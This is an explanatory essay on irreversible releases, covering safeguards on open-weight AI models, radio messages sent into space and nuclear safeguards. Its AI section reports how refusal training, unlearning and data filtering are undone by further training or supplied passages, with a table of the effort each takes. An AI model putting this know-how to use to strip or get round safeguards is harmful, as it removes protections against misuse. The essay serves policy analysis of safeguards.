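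Filtering also failed in a simpler case, when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer and the model used it well. A model connected to a search engine could find many such passages. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped against supplied passages, but none of the combinations withstood supplied passages and further training at once.

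Filtering worked less well for OpenAI, which roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well against narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending software.

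Moonshot has since tried this with hacking. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, it removed cybersecurity data but kept general programming data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. The release therefore improved the best open hacking tool available, though by less than an unfiltered release might have.

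Further training can also restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data, as it partly did with the biological model Evo 2. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing material is hard to find.

The lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* has become more doubtful about filtering. In an autumn forum post, O'Brien (2026) worries that the study was too optimistic and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. The paper had argued that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could search directly. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning was based too closely on the chatbots of 2025. He can program, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

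### What it costs to remove a safeguard

The safeguards differ greatly in how much effort it takes to defeat them:

| Safeguard | What researchers used against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in gpt-oss | A modest amount of further training by OpenAI | Refusals fell to nearly zero and general abilities survived |
| "Unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training | As few as ten training examples | The knowledge came back |
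| Earlier methods meant to resist tampering | Several hundred training steps at most | The safeguards failed |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | The model still knew much less than an unfiltered one |
| Filtered data plus a second safeguard | Further training and supplied passages together | The safeguards failed |

The result for unlearning comes from work that Tse and colleagues cite. They also mention evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If that continues, refusals will hide more of a model's dangerous ability as models grow.

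Further training can also undo safeguards by accident. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the second safeguard, used alone, quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, while filtering kept working. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could accidentally weaken the model's safety training.

In a newer approach, researchers try to put selected abilities into separate parts of a model during training, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the public file. Researchers at Anthropic described such a method in July 2026, but it has so far worked only at small scale, as Tse and colleagues note. If it worked at larger scale, a developer could sell the full model to vetted customers and publish a reduced one. An attacker could still try to teach the reduced model the missing abilities.

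Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this take too much effort to be worthwhile. But only one person has to make the effort, and thousands of language models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already available.

### A trial with novices

All these tests measure what a model can do on a computer, not whether it helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, run with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both attempted practical tasks based on work with viruses.

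Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without finished the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also have been chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

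This trial is better evidence about practical help than any written test, and it suggests that high scores on such tests exaggerated the danger from the models of the time. It supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that written knowledge does not replace practice. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if AI more than tripled the completion rate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups, who may know how to use a model's advice.

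The trial also does not set an upper limit for later models. Participants used models from mid-2025, before agents could work reliably for many hours and before models improved greatly at interpreting problems. The result is still relevant to open-weight models from that period, since their files have not changed. Gpt-oss was roughly as capable in biology as the hosted models of the time, so the trial offers some reassurance about it, but someone can now use it with newer tools.

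### Whether small additions matter

Developers of open models usually defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small, since similar models are already available. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines argued that Inkling was no stronger in dangerous fields than models people could already download, and that defenders were already dealing with those models.

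If this is right, blocking such a release would prevent little harm and give up the benefits of open weights. Open weights let researchers study how easily safeguards fail, which is how many of the weaknesses described above were found. They let smaller companies compete without depending on a handful of large laboratories. Organisations can also defend themselves by using an open model to inspect their own software. The winning team in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, adapted a model to find and fix software flaws.

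The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Imagined as a rule, the test might allow the release of any model up to 5% more capable than the best open model so far. Each released model would become part of the baseline for the next, so twenty releases could raise capability by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

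A defender can answer that most of the accumulation would happen anyway. If a competitor is going to publish an equivalent model in three months, releasing now gives attackers three extra months but makes no long-term difference. This argument works for a single developer who is sure of the competitor's plans. But if five developers reason this way about one another, each can be right that holding back alone would achieve little, even though together they could have kept the model out of circulation. A marginal-risk test that each developer applies separately cannot detect this.

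Whether a model seems safe enough to release also depends on which models it is compared with. In July 2026 two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 in the days between its launch and the release of its weights. They published the findings as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that K3 failed to take control of a component of the Chrome browser in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average.

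However, the agencies had switched off the safeguards on the American hosted models. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A weaker model that always tries may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses and reports the attempt. Marginal risk should therefore be measured against what attackers can get from hosted models, which is harder to establish than a test score.

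### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates from general test scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public hosted models in early December 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reported. In 2024, Epoch had found lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

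These figures give a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. If a hosted model gains a new hacking ability in January, people may be able to download a model with a comparable ability in July or August. Until then, the developer can watch for misuse and let selected organisations repair their software first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Once a comparable model can be downloaded, anyone can use the ability without supervision.

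An open model's lag is an average over many tests, so it may be misleading for any particular danger. Kimi K3 failed completely on the browser tasks, which test an important skill, while doing well elsewhere. The lag also depends partly on developers' choices. Moonshot deliberately held back K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and another developer might not.

### More cautious thresholds

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues tries to take irreversibility into account in the decision to release a model. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. Z.AI therefore has a commercial interest in open release, which makes the framework's call for more caution notable.

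The framework considers four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse, because the model can end up anywhere and in anyone's hands. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They also want developers to judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after altering it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result places the model in one of three zones:

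| Zone | Assessment | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | The developer publishes them |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | The developer releases in stages, admits vetted users or offers a hosted version |
| Red | The model crosses a set limit, for example in hacking or biology | The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model |

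With a hosted model, a developer can manage the yellow zone by checking users' identities and filtering their requests. This isn't possible with open weights, so under the framework, a developer in the yellow zone delays full release or offers a more limited one instead. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other customers could use a hosted version, and Z.AI released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

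The framework does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be and leaves the decision to overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Its treatment of society's resilience is also awkward. Under it, a model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one, but published weights reach both on the same day. A cautious developer would therefore have to consider the least prepared places where the model could do serious damage.

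### Who has to prove what

*Beyond the Binary* puts the burden of proof on the developer, who should release a model openly only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. If Krueger is right that tests cannot show safety, a strict version of this rule would block the open release of almost every powerful model. Anthropic has already faced this problem with a hosted model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it could not rule out that the model might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clear answers to such questions might soon be impossible.

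The opposite rule would block a release only on extraordinary evidence of danger. Its supporters can point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not at first release in full, for fear of misuse. Two graduate students reproduced it that summer. OpenAI released the full version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the model now looks harmless. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also leaned toward this rule in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

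Past false alarms are not the only reason for this rule. The benefits of release are spread among many people, who will never know what they missed if it is blocked, so officials may give those benefits too little weight. A government that can stop publication on weak evidence may also use that power for other purposes, such as protecting favoured companies. And if most models are harmless, most alarms may be false. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A model that sets off the alarm then has only about an 8% chance of being dangerous.

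Whether an 8% chance of danger is enough to stop a release depends on how the possible harm compares with the benefit. If a harmless release brings a benefit b and a dangerous one does harm h, a release does more harm than good on average when the chance of danger exceeds b/(b + h). If the harm is three times the benefit, that threshold is 25%, and the developer should release the model despite the alarm. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the threshold is about 2%, and an 8% chance is ample reason to stop. The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore makes much more sense for a model that might produce convincing spam than for one that might help start a pandemic.

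Releasing in stages can reduce the disagreement, because a period of hosted access produces evidence about actual misuse while the developer can still change course. Thinking Machines favours this approach but warns that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Open models are about three months behind, so a developer who spends half a year on the stages may find that someone else has already published an equivalent model.

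## Physical calculation: messages sent into space

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but nobody can test how the inhabitants of another planet would react to a message. Physicists can, however, calculate the greatest distance at which a message could be detected. That distance varies enormously between the kinds of radio signal that leave Earth.

Television stations, mobile networks and airport radars unintentionally leak radio waves into space. Other antennas send narrow, powerful beams upwards to bounce radar off an asteroid or give commands to a spacecraft, and whatever misses the target keeps going. A deliberate message is a similar beam aimed at a star in the hope that someone there will notice it.

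These categories can overlap. In November 1962 Soviet scientists tested a new planetary radar by sending Venus the Morse code for *mir*, which means both "world" and "peace". Five days later they sent "USSR" and "Lenin". Part of the signal is still travelling between the stars. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) says that this was not strictly an attempt to communicate, but the historian Gabriela Rădulescu argues that it belongs to the history of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

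### Messages since 1974

These are the main deliberate messages since the one from Arecibo:

| Date | Message | Target | Distance in light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | Arecibo message | Star cluster Messier 13 | 25,000 |
| August 1983 | Message to Altair | Altair | 17 |
| May to July 1999 | Cosmic Call 1 | Four stars | 52 to 69 |
| August and September 2001 | Teen Age Message | Six stars | 46 to 68 |
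| July 2003 | Cosmic Call 2 | Five stars | 32 to 46 |
| February 2008 | Across the Universe | Polaris | 433 |
| October 2008 | A Message From Earth | Gliese 581 | 20 |
| August 2009 | Hello From Earth | Gliese 581 | 20 |
| November 2009 | RuBisCo Stars | Three stars | 12.5 to 30 |
| August 2012 | Wow! Signal Reply | Three stars | 41 to 140 |
| 2013 | Lone Signal | Gliese 526 | 18 |
| October 2016 | A Simple Response | Polaris | 433 |
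| October 2017 and May 2018 | Sónar Calling | Luyten's star | 12.4 |

Many senders also had an audience on Earth in mind. The message to Altair marked the fifteenth anniversary of a Japanese comics magazine. A Texas start-up paid for the two Cosmic Calls and went out of business in 2004. The Teen Age Message, which Russian teenagers helped put together, included a live theremin concert.

On 31 May 2025 the European Space Agency transmitted a performance of *The Blue Danube* from its deep-space antenna at Cebreros in Spain, which ESA (2025) called a symbolic gesture. It aimed the antenna at the Voyager 1 probe, not a star. No message to a star in 2026 seems to be widely known, but nobody keeps an official register, so a small private transmission could have gone unnoticed.

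Altair is the only target in the table from which a radio reply could have reached us by now, because the message and the reply each take 17 years to arrive. The Arecibo telescope is no longer operational (Byrd, 2026, *Humanity's 1st intentional signal to space 52 years ago*).

### From power to range

A transmitter without a dish spreads its power in all directions. A dish concentrates the same power into a narrow beam, so a listener inside the beam receives as much as they would from a far stronger transmitter without a dish. The power that stronger transmitter would need is called the effective radiated power. It equals the real transmitter's power multiplied by the antenna's gain, which measures how tightly the antenna focuses the beam.

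For a dish of diameter D and a wavelength λ, the gain is at most (πD/λ)². Arecibo's dish was 305 metres across and its message had a wavelength of 12.6 centimetres, so its gain was at most about 58 million. Multiplying this by the transmitter's power, roughly 450 kilowatts, gives 26 trillion watts for a perfect dish. Real dishes lose some of this, and the usual figure for Arecibo is 20 trillion. By coincidence, *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (Garrett, 2026) gives the same figure for humanity's average energy use. The dish concentrated the transmitter's power without adding to it, so anyone outside the beam would have received very little.

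A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. The range at which a given receiver can detect it therefore grows with the square root of the effective power, and doubling the range takes four times the power. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, use this formula:

d = √[ P × √(t/B) / (4π × S × N) ]

Here d is the range, P the effective power, t the listener's observing time and B the signal's bandwidth. S is how far the signal must stand out from the noise, and N is the receiver's noise level. Doubling the range takes sixteen times the observing time. Narrowing the signal by the same factor has the same effect, because less noise gets in with it.

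Sheikh and colleagues estimated that a listener with the Square Kilometre Array, soon to be humanity's best radio telescope, could detect an Arecibo-strength radar beam from 12,000 light years away after observing for an hour. This assumes a tone only a hundredth of a hertz wide. The 1974 message was about 10 hertz wide and lasted less than three minutes, so the same formula gives a range of about 1,000 light years. To read the message, the listener would have to distinguish each bit, which lasted a tenth of a second, and that is possible only within about 150 light years.

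When the message reaches its star cluster, it will be more than 600 times too faint for such a telescope to detect, although any inhabitants might have a much better one. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) write in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that the message was probably too brief for a realistic chance of detection, and that its senders meant it as a demonstration. The message is also hard to decode, even for humans.

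Later senders chose closer stars. According to GeekWire, the Sónar Calling team sent a message to Luyten's star in October 2017, using a 32-metre antenna in Norway with a peak power of 2 megawatts. At that antenna's frequency, the effective power was roughly 120 billion watts, less than 1% of Arecibo's. But Luyten's star is about 2,000 times closer than the cluster Arecibo targeted, so the signal should be over 20,000 times stronger when it arrives in 2030 than Arecibo's will be when it reaches the cluster.

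### How far away Earth is detectable

Mobile networks are much harder to detect than radar. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) modelled how they would look from nearby stars. Sheikh and colleagues used its peak figure of 4 billion watts to calculate a detection range of 4.0 light years, just short of the nearest star beyond the Sun. They think the true power is probably higher.

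Airport radar may be detectable from further away. In July 2025, researchers in Manchester presented preliminary results estimating the combined output of the world's airport radars at 2,000 trillion watts, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth*. They estimated that a telescope like the one at Green Bank in West Virginia could detect this from up to 200 light years away. Sheikh and colleagues had expected aircraft radar to be no easier to detect than the links to spacecraft. The disagreement may take a while to settle, since Garrett, who worked on the radar study, still listed it as in preparation in May 2026.

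NASA communicates with its distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, which has large dishes in California, Spain and Australia. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) calculates that the Green Bank telescope could detect a typical transmission from the network at a distance of about 23 light years with half an hour of observation. Astronomers know of 128 systems of stars or brown dwarfs within that distance.

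Sheikh and colleagues give 65 light years for the same network, but they seem to have used an effective power several hundred times too low. Fan and colleagues' figures of 20 kilowatts and a gain of 21 million imply an effective power of 420 billion watts. With that power, a very pure tone and the Square Kilometre Array as the receiver, the formula gives about 1,700 light years. Estimates for one beam can therefore differ by a factor of more than 70, depending on the listener's telescope and how narrow the signal is.

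| What the listener detects | Assumed telescope and observing time | Range in light years |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | Square Kilometre Array, 1 hour | 12,000 |
| All airport radar (preliminary) | Similar to Green Bank | 200 |
| A typical spacecraft link | Green Bank, 30 minutes | 23 |
| A laser link to a spacecraft | Keck telescope, 10 hours | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution at its 1980 peak | A planned space telescope, 300 hours | 5.7 |
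| Mobile networks | Square Kilometre Array, 1 hour | 4.0 |
| City lights | A future space telescope, 300 hours | 0.036 |

These are the distances at which a signal would be strong enough to detect once it arrived. Powerful planetary radar dates from the 1960s, so nobody more than about 65 light years away can have received its signals yet.

Garrett describes a shift in Earth's radio leakage over fifty years, from a few powerful transmitters, such as national television stations, to vast numbers of weak ones spread across many frequencies. A listener would have trouble distinguishing any single phone mast, but might detect the faint combined signal of all of them. Garrett calculates that a thousand hours of observation with future telescopes could detect Earth's present leakage from about ten light years away, and a civilisation that leaks a thousand times as much from over 300.

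### Whether it is too late to hide

Many supporters of METI say that Earth is already so easy to detect that a message adds no danger. The best-known version of this argument comes from Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, which helped to send the message to Luyten's star. He told Scientific American that he could hardly imagine a civilisation there that could come and threaten us but could not pick up our television and radio signals.

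Critics reply that this leakage is very weak. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, cite an estimate that 1980 technology could have detected Earth's leakage at the time from only a few light years away. Bentley (2026), in *We may have accidentally sent the strangest messages to 29 alien worlds*, doubts that anyone could decipher our early broadcasts against the background noise of space.

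But a listener can build a bigger telescope. To detect our mobile networks in an hour from Luyten's star, 12 light years away, a listener would need a telescope about ten times as sensitive as the Square Kilometre Array. Anyone who can travel that far could presumably build one. A listener 1,000 light years away would need a telescope over 60,000 times as sensitive as the Array, and it is a much stronger assumption that they could build that.

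Radar beams are powerful enough to detect from far away, but astronomers point them at asteroids and planets, so they rarely hit a star. Billingham and Benford quote Alexander Zaitsev, a leading sender of messages, who thought the chance of our radar reaching an inhabited system was "insignificantly small". Using spacecraft logs, Fan and colleagues found that over twenty years the Deep Space Network's beams covered 84% of directions within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, but less than 3% of directions elsewhere. Luyten's star lies about 16 degrees from that plane, so the 2017 message probably made Earth easier to detect from there.

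Stars close to the plane of the planets' orbits are more likely to lie in the path of our transmissions. NASA sends so many commands to Mars that observers who saw Earth and Mars line up had a 77% chance of being in a beam at the time. Observers who studied our planets' orbits could predict these alignments and would know when to look.

The beams are also brief, so a listener would have to be looking at the right moment. An average direction in the sky received about 39 seconds a year from the Deep Space Network, and the average was only 13 minutes even in the narrow band from which Earth appears to cross the face of the Sun. Deliberate messages have the same problem. The one from Arecibo lasted less than three minutes, and nobody repeated it. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) mentions that an astronomer sent more than 85 hours of 450-kilowatt radar from a 70-metre dish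 over about twenty years. That is some 1,800 times as long as the Arecibo message, at an effective power not far below that of the message.

Critics also say that a message differs from radar because its sender wants a response. It may carry information about us, and listeners may take it as an invitation. They are right, but a listener could easily mistake radar for a message. The same astronomer notes that planetary radar uses pure tones, which carry almost no information but would make excellent beacons.

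If anyone who matters can already detect us, a message into space is unlikely to do harm or to achieve much. If a message is valuable because it is easier to notice or shows that we want to talk, it changes our situation and could make it worse. Supporters can consistently say that a message matters only because it shows willingness to talk, but then they are guessing how the listener will interpret it.

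I think Vakoch's argument is fairly good against the most common fear, an invasion by much more advanced neighbours. It is weaker for distant stars, for stars that our beams have missed and for civilisations with technology like our own. It also assumes that harm requires a journey, but a reply could contain harmful information. Oxygen in our atmosphere has been a sign of life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and neither side can do much about that, though it does not show that anyone here has radio.

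### The cases for transmitting and for waiting

Supporters also give positive reasons for transmitting. Wright and colleagues describe Zaitsev's "SETI paradox", in which every civilisation listens, none transmits, and so none hears anything. Vakoch adds that any civilisation we contact is likely to be older than ours and may no longer use radio much. It may also know about us already and be waiting for us, as the newcomer, to make contact first. In that case, listening alone could fail for ever. A reply might bring scientific knowledge, and even just learning that we are not alone would be important.

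Those who want to wait often object less to the message than to who decides to send it. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, argues that transmitting is a policy question, not scientific research, because its purpose is to provoke a response from someone whose abilities and intentions we do not know. In February 2015, scientists and others, including Elon Musk, signed a statement calling for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sends a message. Billingham and Benford had asked for an international debate four years earlier.

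Other critics go further. Wright and colleagues cite one who calls such transmissions "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". Stephen Hawking compared a visit by aliens to Columbus's arrival in America. A report from NASA workshops in 1991 and 1992 warned against relying on such comparisons, since some encounters between human societies have benefited both sides and none closely resembles contact with another species. One philosopher has recommended sending belligerent messages.

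The weak point in the case for waiting is that nobody has said what would count as enough consent. If every country had to agree, any one of them could block transmission indefinitely, but if only a discussion were required, enthusiasts could hold one and then transmit anyway. The present arrangement is also hard to defend, because it leaves the decision to whoever is most optimistic, as in the unilateralist's curse.

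### Three policies for an unknown risk

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, reduces the dispute to one equation:

U = p × M − C

U is the value of sending a message, p the probability that someone detects it, M the expected value of their response and C the cost. People disagree because nobody knows whether M is positive or negative.

Haqq-Misra argues that nobody can find out whether contact would be good or bad before detecting an alien civilisation, and offers a mathematical proof. He imagines a computer program that examines all the evidence and outputs an answer if the evidence is sufficient. A second program stops running only if the first outputs an answer. Predicting whether the second program will stop is an instance of the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can solve that problem for all programs. Haqq-Misra concludes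 that no method can determine the risk of METI either.

The proof fails because it runs in the wrong direction. To show that a question is as hard as the halting problem, you have to turn the halting problem into that question. Haqq-Misra instead turns his question into the halting problem, which is also possible with easy questions, such as whether seven is prime. Turing also proved only that no single method works for every program, which leaves open whether we can answer one particular question.

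The conclusion is still plausible for a simpler reason, which Haqq-Misra credits to an earlier paper by Alan Penny. Telescopes may find planets with oxygen or even city lights, but we cannot use them to learn in advance how the inhabitants would treat us. Waiting has quasi-option value only if we learn something in the meantime. Haqq-Misra therefore argues that a moratorium justified as a pause for research would in practice last until SETI succeeded.

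This goes too far, since research could still improve our estimate of p. If astronomers found no signs of life on the nearest hundred suitable planets, the risk and the possible benefit of messaging them would both shrink. The argument also does not affect Michaud's position, because people can debate and give or refuse consent without learning anything about aliens.

Haqq-Misra sets out three policies, each based on a different assumption about M. *Precautionary malevolence* assumes that contact would probably do net harm, so nobody should transmit at least until SETI succeeds. Some of its supporters would wait even longer, until humanity is more morally mature. Haqq-Misra asks why people who don't intend to reply for thousands of years should bother to listen.

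*Assumed benevolence* takes M to be positive, so humanity should consider transmitting as well as listening. Transmission need not start immediately, because better telescopes will supply a better list of targets, which should make messaging cheaper. The expected benefit must also exceed the cost.

*Preliminary neutrality* sets M at zero. The value of a message is then minus its cost, so public money should go elsewhere, but there is no reason to stop private enthusiasts from paying for their own messages. If either listening or messaging leads to a discovery, all transmissions should stop while the world discusses what to do.

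Haqq-Misra proposed neutrality himself, and it comes closest to what happens now, but I find the case for it weak. He cites the lack of replies to messages that could have had one by now, which in the table above means only the message to Altair. Setting M at zero treats complete indifference the same as an even gamble between an enormous benefit and an equally large disaster, and many people would refuse that gamble on behalf of everyone else. Stopping after a discovery would not affect messages already on their way.

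### The rules, and who can transmit

Wright and colleagues found in 2022 that messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) faced no significant restrictions apart from a lack of government money. The scientists' declaration of principles is not binding and does not cover such messages. A powerful transmitter normally needs a radio licence, but licensing authorities mainly want to stop transmitters from interfering with one another.

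Sheikh and colleagues' formula suggests that a message can reach a nearby star with much less than a major radio observatory. An analysis that Wright and colleagues criticise assumed that communicating with another star requires one of these observatories, of which there are around a dozen, and that may be true for a distant star cluster. But suppose the inhabitants of Luyten's star happen to watch Earth for an hour with the equivalent of the Square Kilometre Array while somebody transmits a simple tone one hertz wide. For them to notice it, the sender needs an effective power of about 220 million watts. A transmitter of about 500 watts, which uses less power than a kettle, could provide this through a ten-metre dish at typical spacecraft frequencies.

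The same equipment could send a readable message at roughly one bit a minute. At that rate, resending the 1,679-bit Arecibo message would take about 28 hours. Universities, companies and wealthy individuals could therefore do it, provided that the listeners had a good telescope and kept listening for long enough. To reach less attentive listeners or more distant stars, a sender would still need a large dish.

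### Telling a message from routine traffic

Senders have usually announced their messages because they wanted publicity. Someone who sent one secretly would be hard to catch. The Arecibo message radiated about 21 kilowatt-hours of energy, less than an average American home uses in a day, and aiming an existing dish at a star leaves nothing behind at the site.

The beam is difficult to intercept. At its higher frequency, a 70-metre Deep Space Network dish produces a beam 0.038 degrees wide, which is about 330 metres across at an altitude of 500 kilometres. A satellite in low orbit would pass through it in less than a twentieth of a second. Somebody with a receiver near the dish might pick up stray radiation and record the signal, but without knowing the format, they could not easily tell a message to aliens from commands to a spacecraft. Laser beams are narrower still. Sheikh and colleagues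 found no record of a laser message, but space agencies are testing lasers for ordinary communication.

The direction of the dish is a better clue. NASA publishes its antenna schedules, so an observer could notice a dish pointing where there is no known spacecraft or planet. A sender could avoid notice by waiting until a spacecraft passed in front of the chosen star. The schedules do not give the power of each transmission, and they cover only NASA's network. Fan and colleagues had no logs for China's network, which has transmitters of 15 to 18 kilowatts.

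Even with complete logs, an inspector would have too much to check. The Deep Space Network's transmissions from 2005 to 2024 total 92.5 years of antenna time, or about 270,000 sessions if each lasted three hours. Suppose one session contained a secret message, and the inspector had a test that always detected such a message and wrongly flagged only one routine session in a thousand. The inspector would still have to investigate about 270 false alarms along with the real case, and it would already be too late to recall the message.

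## Measurements of physical traces: what outside monitors can and cannot see

The best-developed system of monitoring based on physical traces is nuclear safeguards, under which the IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants to weapons. Its inspectors have material to weigh and count, unlike an inspector searching 270,000 antenna sessions for one secret message. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

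### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear safeguards work like an audit. A plant's operator records the material that arrives, leaves and stays in stock, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. They can count fuel assemblies, but they have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. Between visits, cameras and seals make it harder for anyone to move material unnoticed.

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which needs far more processing.

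The time inspectors allow themselves depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

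These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. Detection should take about as long as conversion, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*, so inspectors have to check plutonium metal more often than used fuel. Countries are also supposed to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it.

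A country can hide missing material from inspectors by replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during their visit. Some material also sticks to the inside of pipes, where it is hard to measure. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the error could hide the loss of 8 kilograms, a whole significant quantity. But taking plutonium still reduces the stock it came from, even if the measurements don't detect the loss.

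### The designs on the Tinners' computers

Copying a weapon design leaves no such shortfall. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computer files from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, members of the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. The network had sold Libya equipment for enriching uranium, along with blueprints for a Chinese warhead of the 1960s. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the Swiss got past the encryption and found, among more than 1,000 megabytes of files, designs for nuclear weapons smaller and more advanced than the one in Libya's blueprints.

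When Libya gave up its weapons programme, the IAEA sealed the blueprints and officials moved them to Washington. The Tinners, who had begun working for the CIA, are believed to have handed over centrifuge parts they had not yet shipped. Apparently they did not mention the electronic designs, and nobody could have inferred from the parts that those designs existed.

A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people had probably received the designs too, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. Investigators reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. The Swiss government had its own set destroyed. Albright points out that this may have made the Tinners harder to prosecute, because their lawyers could now say the lost files would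 have cleared them.

The seal on Libya's nuclear weapon blueprints did not prove that nobody had copied them. Safeguards were never meant to track drawings, but they still offer some protection after a design gets out, because anyone using it needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for. When other kinds of information are released, how much protection remains depends on whether recipients also need something that outsiders can see.

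### The size of the act

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a playing card. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, can transfer the whole file in about 13 minutes.

Biological information is far more compact. An influenza genome has about 13,500 letters. With four possible letters, each takes two bits, so the genome takes about 27,000 bits, or 3.4 kilobytes. The largest standard QR code holds just under 3 kilobytes, so the genome would fit in two.

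| What somebody sends | Size | Time on a 10-gigabit line |
|---|---|---|
| An influenza genome | 3.4 kilobytes | 3 millionths of a second |
| Files the size of the Tinners' | 1 gigabyte | 0.8 seconds |
| A model with one trillion one-byte weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 21 minutes |

Moonshot AI stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, according to the model's description page, *Kimi K3*, so the model takes up less space than its number of weights might suggest. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes and need about 75 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

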